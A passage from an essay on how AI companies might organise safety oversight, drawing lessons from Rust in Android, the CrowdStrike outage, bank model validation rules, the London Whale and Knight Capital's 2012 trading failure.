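
The slowest tenth of fixes took longer than the figures in the last column. Only the threefold rise for planning defects was statistically significant, and no increase in the data was close to a hundredfold.

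The study covers a particular kind of project. Half of the teams had six people or fewer, and half of the projects lasted 61 days or less. All used the Team Software Process, a development method with frequent reviews. Two of the researchers work for an organization that promotes it. About a quarter of the defects were in documentation. The data also stop before delivery, so they leave out repairs made after other people have started to depend on a system, which are presumably the most expensive.

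The researchers measured how long repairs took, so their data would also exclude any defect that a team waived instead of repairing. Larkfield's credential would not have appeared as a six-week fix, because Larkfield never made the fix. If companies tend to waive the late findings that would take longest to fix, records of completed repairs will make late findings seem quicker to fix than they are.

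Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems and in basic architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier as opposed to the software for its radar displays. That distinction seems right for AI systems too. Correcting an agent's error message probably takes as much work in March as in January, but changing which credentials it holds takes far more once other tools rely on them. A safety team with limited time should therefore focus on the few early decisions that others will build on, and it can leave most ordinary defects to later checks without much loss.

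### Making a flaw hard to write

Some early decisions prevent a kind of flaw from arising. Suppose a program looks up customers by name, and builds each database command by joining fixed text to whatever the user typed. A user who types part of a command instead of a name may then be able to read or delete other people's records.

A company could train its engineers to avoid this and have reviewers inspect every query, or it could use a secure-by-design library that removes the dangerous operation. The library accepts only commands that a programmer has written in the source code, and it passes the user's text to the database separately, as data that the database never runs as a command. An engineer who tries to join the two gets an error before any reviewer sees the code.

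Programming languages can do this for larger classes of flaw. A C or C++ program that has reserved space for 100 numbers may read or write a 101st, in memory that holds other data. Attackers can use such memory-safety errors to take control of a device. Rust gives programmers similar control over hardware, but its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, normally rejects code that could use memory after giving it up. The compiler also adds checks that stop the program if it reaches past the end of the space it reserved.

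Google has been moving new Android code to Rust and other memory-safe languages for several years. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

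The falling share of memory-safety vulnerabilities overstates the improvement in Android's overall security. If the counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and probably more than 100 in 2024. The increase could reflect more code or more thorough searching. Rust doesn't stop a program from showing data to the wrong person, and neither would any other language that only made memory safe.

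Rust has a very large effect on the class of flaws it is designed to prevent. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's older C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about five million lines, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if that code contained ten more flaws, the density would be 2.2 per million lines, about 450 times lower than in the older code.

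Security usually slows development, but Android seems to have avoided that delay. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep restricted the comparison to Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages. The work may still differ, for instance if engineers choose Rust for new components and use C++ mainly to patch old ones.

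### Technology or organisation?

Most of the people writing Android's Rust code are ordinary platform developers, so Android's numbers are not evidence that security teams should own products. These developers design and build their own components, and Rust protects those components no matter who runs them. In the formula for escaped flaws, Rust raises p, the share of flaws that early design prevents, and a product team can raise p just as well as a safety team can.

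The organisation still has to make such a choice possible. Somebody had to decide that new code should be memory-safe, pay for the training and make Rust work with the rest of Android. Reviews became much faster between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had got better at Rust. A security team that could only approve finished components could not have done any of this, because the developers would already have chosen a language. The security team needed influence over requirements and tools, which is much less than full ownership.

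The compiler is also a kind of gate, but it acts very early. It reports errors within seconds, while the engineer still remembers what the line was for, and its rules don't loosen when a launch date is near. Programmers can waive some of those rules for code the compiler cannot verify by putting it in a block marked "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, which reviewers can find by their label.

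Android's one near miss came from unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling component, and Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on most devices, because Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory, surrounds large blocks with off-limits regions. The error would have caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. The crash reports were unclear, which slowed the response, but Google has since made them clearer. The allocator was a useful second protection, even for code written with the better tool.

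A compiler can enforce memory safety because the rules are exact. Many rules about privilege, such as "this agent may not write to its own logs", are also exact enough for software to enforce. A rule such as "this agent will not mislead its users" is not, so a safety team still has to rely on testing and judgement to check it.

### Who holds the keys

Security teams commonly own the systems that check who a person or program is and issue the passwords, cryptographic keys and temporary credentials needed to access everything else. Product teams rarely object, because customers do not choose a product for its internal login system and running one is a nuisance.

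There are good reasons for one team to issue all credentials. If every product team issued its own, the company would get many versions of the same service, as Google did with logging, and a weakness in any of them might let an attacker in. During an attack, a single team can revoke a stolen key everywhere. It can also make short-lived credentials the easiest to use. If the standard credential lasts an hour, engineers in a hurry will use it.

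At Larkfield, this would have solved much of the January problem without making the safety team build a coding agent. If the safety team had owned the only service that issues credentials, and all of those credentials expired, the tools team's quickest way to get the agent working would have been the safe one. The safety team would have needed to know a lot about credentials but fairly little about coding agents.

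However, such a service concentrates risk. If it stops working, no engineer or agent can do anything, and whoever controls it can reach whatever it protects. A company that moves protection into a shared layer has fewer systems to worry about, but a mistake in one of them has much greater consequences.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells software called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see almost everything and is hard for attackers to switch off. But an error there can crash the whole machine.

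On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that did that. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected computers crashed every time they restarted and so could not download the correction. Staff had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1% of the total. They included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in technology outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

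CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis that August. The update was a data file that described suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. Its format had 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that used the file supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The July file required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list of 20 and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker let the file through because it was written as if Falcon would supply 21 values.

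This was a memory-safety error, a kind now rare in Android's new code. A language like Rust would have prevented the stray read but might not have prevented the outage, because a program that halts abruptly inside the kernel can also crash the machine. Someone would also have had to decide how Falcon should handle a bad file, for example by ignoring it and continuing to run.

The more important failure was in the release. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the Falcon program extensively and let customers stay a version or two behind. It did not apply those precautions to data files, which it sent to all customers at once so that Falcon could recognise new attacks quickly. But new data can change what a privileged program does as much as new code can. Developers who relabel a launch as a minor update exploit the same kind of gap, although CrowdStrike had a legitimate reason for its policy.

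Releasing in stages would have limited the damage whatever the cause. If the file had gone first to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, 85,000 would have failed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release. The technique was not new. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in live systems and recommends releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and having a safe way to reverse a change.

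CrowdStrike then made Falcon check the number of values before reading them, and tested the files more widely. It began releasing them in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrive. It also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code and the company's quality process. Microsoft now expects security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and has been working with them on ways to run their products outside the kernel, where a similar mistake would do less harm.

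CrowdStrike is an imperfect comparison for an AI company's safety team. It sells its product and competes on how quickly it responds to new threats, so its engineers were under commercial pressure that in-house safety staff may not feel. But they were specialists in preventing harm who owned a highly privileged system from design to operation, and they still missed a mismatch between 20 and 21 input fields. Larkfield's safety team would be taking the same kind of risk if it owned the credential service and updated it for all 400 engineers at once.

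## What do banks show about having models checked by people who did not build them?

Banks have long asked people who did not build a model to check it. At one German bank, reviewers with the power to refuse mortgages cut defaults among borderline applications by more than half. But at JPMorgan in 2012, a separate review group approved a faulty model on a condition that nobody enforced. Separating reviewers from builders probably helps, but reviewers also need enough standing to make people act on their findings.

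### How a bank checks a model

For fifteen years the standard account of these checks was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model as a method that applies statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default or how much a trading desk could lose in a day. A model can cause harm because it contains errors, or because someone uses a sound model for a purpose it does not suit.

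The process starts with an inventory of every model in the bank, kept by one party. It records each model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, any exceptions to policy, and the people who built and validated it. The inventory should include models still under development, so validators can learn of a model before anyone depends on it. Larkfield's safety team, which first saw the coding agent's design documents in March, had no such inventory.

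Validators examine the model's design by reading the developers' evidence, comparing the method with alternatives and changing the inputs slightly to see whether the estimates jump. Once the model is in use, they monitor whether its data are still accurate and how often staff override its results. They also compare its estimates with what happened. This is called back-testing when the estimates are forecasts for a period not used to build the model.

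Back-testing needs a lot of data. Value-at-risk, or VaR, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period. If the one-day 95% VaR is $50 million, the portfolio should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty, or three days in 60. Suppose validators reject any model that has six or more such losses in 60 days. If the days are independent, they will wrongly reject a correct model about 8% of the time. They will also pass a model with twice the expected number of these losses about 44% of the time. With 250 days of data and a threshold of 18 losses, they will still wrongly reject a correct model about 8% of the time, but they will pass the faulty one only about 5% of the time.

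The validators' findings determine whether and how a bank can use a model. Under SR 11-7, a bank should reject a model whose flaws are too severe to correct. If the flaws are significant but correctable, it should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until they are fixed. Control staff may grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, but these should come with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use in the meantime. Larkfield's ninety-day waiver was similar to these exceptions in that it had a deadline and a condition.

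The business unit still owns the model and is accountable for its performance. It normally designs, builds and runs the model, while control staff can restrict the model's use and monitor any limits. This is gating, but it differs from late review because the reviewers keep their powers after launch. Under financial rules in some areas, the risk function builds the model itself.

### Effective challenge

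The central idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Even an excellent review does not meet this definition if everyone ignores it. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have better incentives when they are further removed from development, and when their pay and the company's culture reward criticism. Competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and support from senior management. The agencies suggested looking for evidence of influence in a pattern of cases where validation led to changes in models or their use. An AI company could apply this test to its safety team by counting how many launches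 the team changed in the past year, although a low count could also mean that the product teams had taken the safety team's advice early.

The agencies treated independence as a means to objectivity. Validators should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result, but separate reporting lines are only one way to achieve objectivity. Developers may even do some of the validation, provided an independent party reviews that work critically and runs additional tests. This is a sensible answer to the problem that developers know more than reviewers, because it uses the developers' knowledge but leaves the judgment to someone else.

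SR 11-7 also explains why users are poor substitutes for validators: users tend to challenge only the results that hurt them. A trading desk will complain about a model that overstates its risk, but has little reason to complain about one that understates it.

### Does a second reviewer reduce losses?

The cleanest evidence comes from a study of mortgage lending, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), in which the economist Tobias Berg examined more than 75,000 applications at a large German bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank scored each application on recorded facts about the borrower. Loan officers could approve applications on the safer side of a cut-off score themselves, but a risk manager also had to approve the riskier ones.

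Applications just on either side of such a cut-off are nearly alike, except that a risk manager reviews one group, so a sudden difference in defaults at the cut-off is probably due to the review. Berg found that risk managers' involvement reduced the default rate by more than 50%.

This is a large effect, and it is stronger evidence of cause than DORA's surveys of software teams. But a comparison like this depends on loan officers not steering weak applications to the unreviewed side. If they did, defaults there would rise and the review would look more effective than it was.

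Berg's risk managers did considerably better than the hypothetical late gate in the formula for escaped flaws, which removed only 30% of flaws. But they also had an easier job. When a bank refuses a mortgage, it loses one customer, and nobody has to spend six weeks rebuilding anything. Defaults are also common enough for a risk manager to learn from.

The result applies most directly to applications near the cut-off, and to defaults rather than profits. A risk manager who refused every application would eliminate defaults but also end the bank's mortgage lending. Because the risk managers checked individual loans, the study does not show how often validators find errors in models.

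### Strong and weak risk functions

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at just over seventy large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index is based on factors such as whether the company has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee meets.

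Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shareholders lost less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

The study is more relevant to an AI company than Berg's because it concerns rare, severe losses and the standing of a whole department, but it is weaker evidence of cause. Cautious boards may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous investments, in which case an incautious board would gain little by copying the appointment. The sample also leaves out Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, which were investment banks, not bank holding companies, when they collapsed. The index probably also misses informal influence, since it relies largely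 on titles, pay and committee meetings.

### Adjusting inputs until the model agrees

A validated model can still fail if its users control its inputs. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), by Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, examined roughly 240,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. The bank decided these loans by score alone and paid loan officers partly for the volume they lent. An officer whose applicant was refused could change the applicant's details and try again.

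Officers made more attempts when an application was close to the cut-off. When the bank moved the cut-off, the repeated attempts shifted to applications near the new one, which would be unlikely if officers were only correcting typing errors. Loans that had needed more attempts also defaulted more often, so at least some of the changes made the applications less accurate.

After losing discretion over the decision, the officers had therefore exercised it over the data instead. An independent validator who tested only the scoring formula would have missed the problem, but would have found it in a log of every attempt.

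Any gate that relies on a fixed threshold and evidence from the builders has the same weakness. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the product team is allowed to run the test ten times and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 40%. A safety team can prevent this by running the test itself or by requiring the product team to submit every result.

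### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its traders in London also held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the face value of these positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Traders outside the office began calling Bruno Iksil, one of the London traders, the London Whale. In early 2013, a task force of JPMorgan managers and a US Senate subcommittee published accounts of what followed.

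In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. JPMorgan raised the bank-wide limit temporarily, while the office pressed for approval of a new VaR model. A mathematician in the office had built it, and he had never built a VaR model before. The office therefore supplied the model that would measure its own risk, when a lower VaR would help it get back under its limit.

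The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, reviewed the model. According to the task force, the group required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results well enough. It noticed that staff ran the calculation by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another, but approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office did not finish the automation, and the reviewers did not check whether it had.

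The new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, so the office was back under its limit without having sold any positions. Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error. The model needed the relative change in certain rates, which is the difference between the new and old rates divided by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct relative change would be 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Markets therefore looked about half as volatile as they were.

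In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The positions eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in 2013.

The reviewers missed the error in the formula. They did find the manual process that made such errors likely, but they effectively waived that finding by approving the model without enforcing the condition. Nine months earlier, SR 11-7 had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk and had asked for deadlines and limits on exceptions. The business was in a hurry, and the reviews failed even though the bank had the right organisation on paper and good written advice.

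It's less clear that a correct VaR would have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April, and the office kept trading despite them. Managers who ignored so many other warnings might have ignored this one or raised the limit again. The case is good evidence that late approval under pressure can fail, but weaker evidence that better validation alone would have prevented the $6.2 billion loss.

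Giving the Model Review Group ownership of the model might have helped, since the group would have had no reason to want a low VaR. A simpler remedy would have been to make the approval expire on a fixed date unless the office had completed the automation. If the office missed that date, it would have had to ask for an extension to keep using the model.

### "A wholly misplaced sense of security"

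The UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after banks were caught manipulating the Libor benchmark interest rate. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Commission concluded that the three lines scheme had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the scheme had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the work had become box-ticking.

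Defenders of the three-lines scheme reply that these are failures to apply it. They say the scheme calls for a second line with status, and that abolishing the lines would not give anyone more of it. Bank supervisors broadly took this view. The Basel Committee kept the three lines in its 2015 principles on corporate governance, and asked banks for an independent risk function with enough stature, resources and access to the board.

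The reply is partly reasonable, and Ellul and Yerramilli's results fit it, because their index largely measures the second line's status. But if every failure counts as poor application, no failure can be evidence against the scheme. A scheme that works only when the second line has high status is hard to apply in firms where the front line earns the money, even with a better organisation chart.

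The Commission's complaint about accountability is harder to answer. When three groups check a risk, each may assume that another has dealt with it. At JPMorgan, the office could treat the group's approval as proof that the model was sound, while the group could treat the automation as the office's job. The Commission wanted banks to assign important responsibilities to named senior people, and Britain introduced rules to do this in 2016. An AI company could likewise name a senior person to hold each decision right over a powerful system, starting with the power to stop it.

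### What the supervisors changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The OCC issued the new guidance to the banks it supervises in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject and two other bulletins.

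The agencies kept effective challenge and still ask for expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. They now describe it as running through a model's whole life, starting with development, which is closer to early involvement. They also kept the examination of a model's design, the comparison of its estimates with outcomes, and monitoring. They dropped many of the firmer expectations, as the table shows.

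| Question | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates? | Generally people with no role in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict | Experts independent enough to remain objective |
| May a bank use a model before validation? | Yes, if validation is not feasible, for example because data are scarce, with other controls | Yes, in circumstances such as an urgent business need, with appropriate controls |
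| What if validators find significant flaws? | No use, or very tight constraints, until the bank resolves them | The bank considers whether to adjust or rebuild the model |
| How often should banks review a model? | At least once a year | It depends on the model and how much it changes |
| Who can restrict a model? | Control staff should have the authority | No specific role has this authority |
| Should the bank keep an inventory? | Yes, for the whole firm | Common industry practice |

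The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was in effect a rule, according to an opinion article in American Banker.

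The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. This is partly a change of emphasis, since SR 11-7 had already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. The new position also makes sense for a small bank where only two people understand a model. But rigour is much harder to verify from outside than a reporting line. The task force criticised JPMorgan's review only after the losses, whereas anyone could have seen beforehand that the modeller worked for the office.

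The new example of an urgent business need seems riskier. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had an urgent need in January 2012 because it was over its limit. The agencies do ask a bank in this position to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. But JPMorgan's reviewers also set a condition, and SR 26-2 no longer mentions deadlines for completing validation or says who should be able to restrict the model.

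### AI systems fall outside the guidance

SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies left these out because both are new and changing quickly. A bank should rely on its general risk management to decide what controls they need.

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information soon on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request had not appeared by 9 July, when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned. The American Banker article supports the decision to stop applying SR 11-7 to language models, but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place.

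The OCC partly filled the gap on its own in November with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls the technology "super intelligence", which here covers everything the law previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests that stronger controls and more independent validation may be appropriate where a failure would have worse consequences. It recommends classifying systems by those consequences, by how much power to act the bank gives them and by how much human oversight they have, instead of by technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is close to sorting systems by privilege, and it would rank Larkfield's coding agent near the top whichever model it used.

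The framework gives examiners ideas to consider and places no new obligations on banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that banks may vary how independent their checks are for each use, considering how quickly a system changes and how much it depends on outside suppliers. A bank could therefore let the builders of an agent validate it without breaching either document, even if the agent could move customers' money.

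## Where do financial rules make the risk function the owner?

In the European Union, a bank that relies on its own credit ratings must make a risk unit that grants no loans responsible for those ratings, and other staff must check that unit's work. The global standard for trading risk divides the work similarly. Both sets of rules put risk staff in charge of measuring risk but leave lending and trading to the business. A related American rule gives brokers sole control of the limits on orders they send to an exchange but does not specify which department should exercise it.

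### The owner of a bank's ratings

A bank must hold capital to absorb losses on its loans. With its supervisor's permission, it can base the amount partly on its own rating systems, which sort borrowers into grades and estimate how likely those in each grade are to default. If the estimate for a grade falls from 2% to 1%, the bank generally needs less capital for the same loans. Loan officers therefore benefit from generous ratings, and so do managers who want the bank to lend more.

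Article 190 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, makes a credit risk control unit responsible for designing or selecting a bank's internal credit rating systems, implementing them, and their performance. The unit also checks whether the rating criteria still predict defaults, documents every change and alters the models when necessary. It must be independent of the staff and managers who grant or renew loans, and it reports directly to senior management. The EU's 2024 revision of the regulation left the article unchanged.

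The unit has real ownership of a measuring instrument, but it does not make the loans. Larkfield's safety team would be in a similar position if it owned only the credential service.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) requires supervisors to verify that the head of a bank's credit risk control unit belongs to senior management. They must also verify that the unit's senior managers and the managers in charge of lending report to different members of the bank's management body, and that the unit's staff pay does not depend on lending.

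Loan officers can still influence individual ratings. The Commission observes that people who grant loans tend to rate borrowers too favourably, because better ratings mean more sales. If a bank lets staff override its rating system, someone independent of lending must therefore approve the result. That check would catch an open override, but perhaps not the repeated changes to applicants' details that Berg, Puri and Rocholl found.

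### Who checks the owner?

A unit that designs a rating system may be reluctant to find fault with it, but Article 190 lists "active participation" in validation among the unit's duties. The 2022 regulation therefore requires supervisors to verify that the validators are different people from both the system's designers and the credit risk control staff. The Commission's stated aim is to limit the incentive to disguise a model's weaknesses. Under Article 191, internal auditors review the rating systems and the bank's lending operations at least once a year, and the 2022 regulation extends this review to the credit risk control unit and the validators.

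| Group | What it does | Whom it must be separate from |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Grant and renew loans, using the ratings | The three groups below |
| Credit risk control unit | Designs, implements and monitors the rating systems | Lenders |
| Validators | Test the systems before use and regularly afterwards | Lenders, designers and credit risk control staff |
| Internal audit | Reviews the work of all the other groups | Everyone who operates the rating systems |

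This resembles the combination of an owner and a separate check, which let through the fewest flaws in the earlier illustration. It also needs many people who understand rating systems, so the Commission makes some allowances. A bank's validation unit and credit risk control unit may report to the same senior manager, but supervisors must verify that nobody unduly influences the validators and that the bank acts on their findings promptly. A smaller bank may have no separate validation unit if it effectively separates the validators from their colleagues, unless the bank is important enough to threaten the financial system. An AI company with only a handful of people able to test its most powerful agent could similarly accept less separation between teams in exchange for closer checks on whether anyone acts on the findings.

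Validators must examine a new or materially changed rating system before the bank uses it, a stricter requirement than the American guidance in SR 26-2.

The Commission also penalizes banks for unfinished work. Once a rating is more than twelve months old, the bank must calculate its capital more cautiously, and the adjustment should grow with the delay. A bank also may not add a safety margin to its estimates instead of correcting a faulty model. Larkfield's ninety-day waiver put no such pressure on the tools team, because the coding agent kept all its access until the last day. If the agent had lost one privilege every thirty days, the team would have had a strong reason to replace the credential sooner.

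### Trading risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, in force in its current version since January 2023, is the global standard for losses on trading. A bank that wants to use its own models to calculate capital must have a risk control unit that is independent of the traders. That unit designs and implements the bank's system for managing market risk. It reports daily on the models' output and on how the bank's risks compare with its trading limits, and it regularly back-tests the models. A separate unit must validate them at least once a year.

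Under this division of work, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office would not have supplied the model that measured its own risk in 2012. But the rules do not give the risk control unit the power to stop trading. The unit reports daily to managers, who must be senior enough to make individual traders cut their positions. A better model will not help much if those managers ignore the reports.

The standard partly compensates for this with a rule that does not depend on anyone having the courage to enforce it. Each trading desk has to keep passing tests that compare the model with the desk's actual results. A desk that fails must calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula instead of the model. Like Google's error budget, the rule sets the consequence before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

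The EU's 2019 market-risk rule, as reproduced by Better Regulation (2019), combined ownership with validation by making the risk control unit responsible for both designing and validating the model. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1085* (2024) sets stricter limits on outside companies. A company that helped develop a bank's method may not help validate the model, and the bank may not outsource the tasks reserved for its risk control unit. The Commission wants the bank to understand its own model, which is also a sensible concern for an AI company that buys its monitoring software.

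### Who may change a limit on orders?

A broker that belongs to a stock exchange can send orders straight to it. Some brokers used to let customers send orders under the brokers' identities without checking the orders first, even though the brokers were responsible for the trades, so a customer's faulty program could have ruined a broker.

In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Brokers must have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed the customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit. The checks must also catch orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or extremely large orders. The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so only its own staff may change a customer's limit during the day. In *Risk Management Controls for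 Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC objected that a customer who controlled the checks "would be policing itself".

The SEC allows one exception, for customers that are themselves registered brokers. Under a written contract, they may run certain regulatory checks, such as whether an investment suits the buyer, because they know the buyer better than the broker does, but the broker can never hand over the financial limits.

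SEC staff wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may not let an excessive order through and then rush to cancel it. A broker may raise a limit that has just blocked an order, but it must follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. A broker under pressure can therefore still raise its limits, as JPMorgan did, although it would leave a record.

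The market access rule is weaker evidence for ownership by a risk function than the European rules are. It separates a broker from its customers, and the SEC's explanation refers only to "appropriate" staff of the broker. When a broker trades with its own money, the people who set the limit may work in the same department as the people who want to exceed it, and giving the firm exclusive control does not separate them.

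### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. For each large order it received, its automatic router sent smaller orders to exchanges until the large one was filled. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned. The SEC reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

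The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on.

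In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. Releasing the code in stages gave no protection, probably because no orders used the setting until the programme began.

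Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's staff received 97 automatic emails, each naming the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders continuously.

Senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so Power Peg began to run on those too.

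In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced the $12 million settlement as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

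### The missing power to stop

Knight lacked several ordinary precautions, and the SEC thought a second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. But the decision right missing on the day was the power to stop the router. Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally, and had not told its technology staff when to disconnect it from the market. A senior manager could presumably have ordered a shutdown, but without a rule about when to do so, staff tried to diagnose the problem first.

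An automatic stop would have been even better, because the losses grew so fast. Knight already had one that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they passed their limits. The router's unwanted positions eventually reached more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit, so even a crude connection between that limit and the router would probably have saved the firm.

Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls the year before, but it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which was a poor way to find missing ones. In later reviews, a senior member of the business unit under review had to approve the reviewers' work, which gave the unit a say in the result. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of Knight's desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether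 its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The SEC's order mentions a 2012 case against the New York Stock Exchange, whose compliance department had played no part in designing, implementing or operating the systems that broke the rules. Knight's compliance staff were involved, but they did not have a control of their own between the router and the market.

A risk team that owned such a control would have needed a limit on the firm's total position and the technical means to enforce it, but it would not have needed to know that Power Peg existed. This is a good argument for giving a safety team the last check before an agent's actions take effect, even if the team knows far less about the agent than its builders do. The team would still need to release changes to that check carefully, as CrowdStrike's outage showed.

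### Have these rules reduced failures?

It is hard to tell whether banks' ratings would be worse if lenders ran them. Every EU bank that uses its own ratings to set its capital must have a credit risk control unit, so researchers cannot compare it with a similar bank where lenders run the ratings. Banks that use the standard formulas instead differ in too many other ways to serve as a comparison. In July 2025 the European Central Bank (2025) refined what it expects of validation and internal audit in its guide to internal models. Supervisors evidently still saw something to clarify, but that doesn't show how often ratings go wrong or whether lenders would have done worse.

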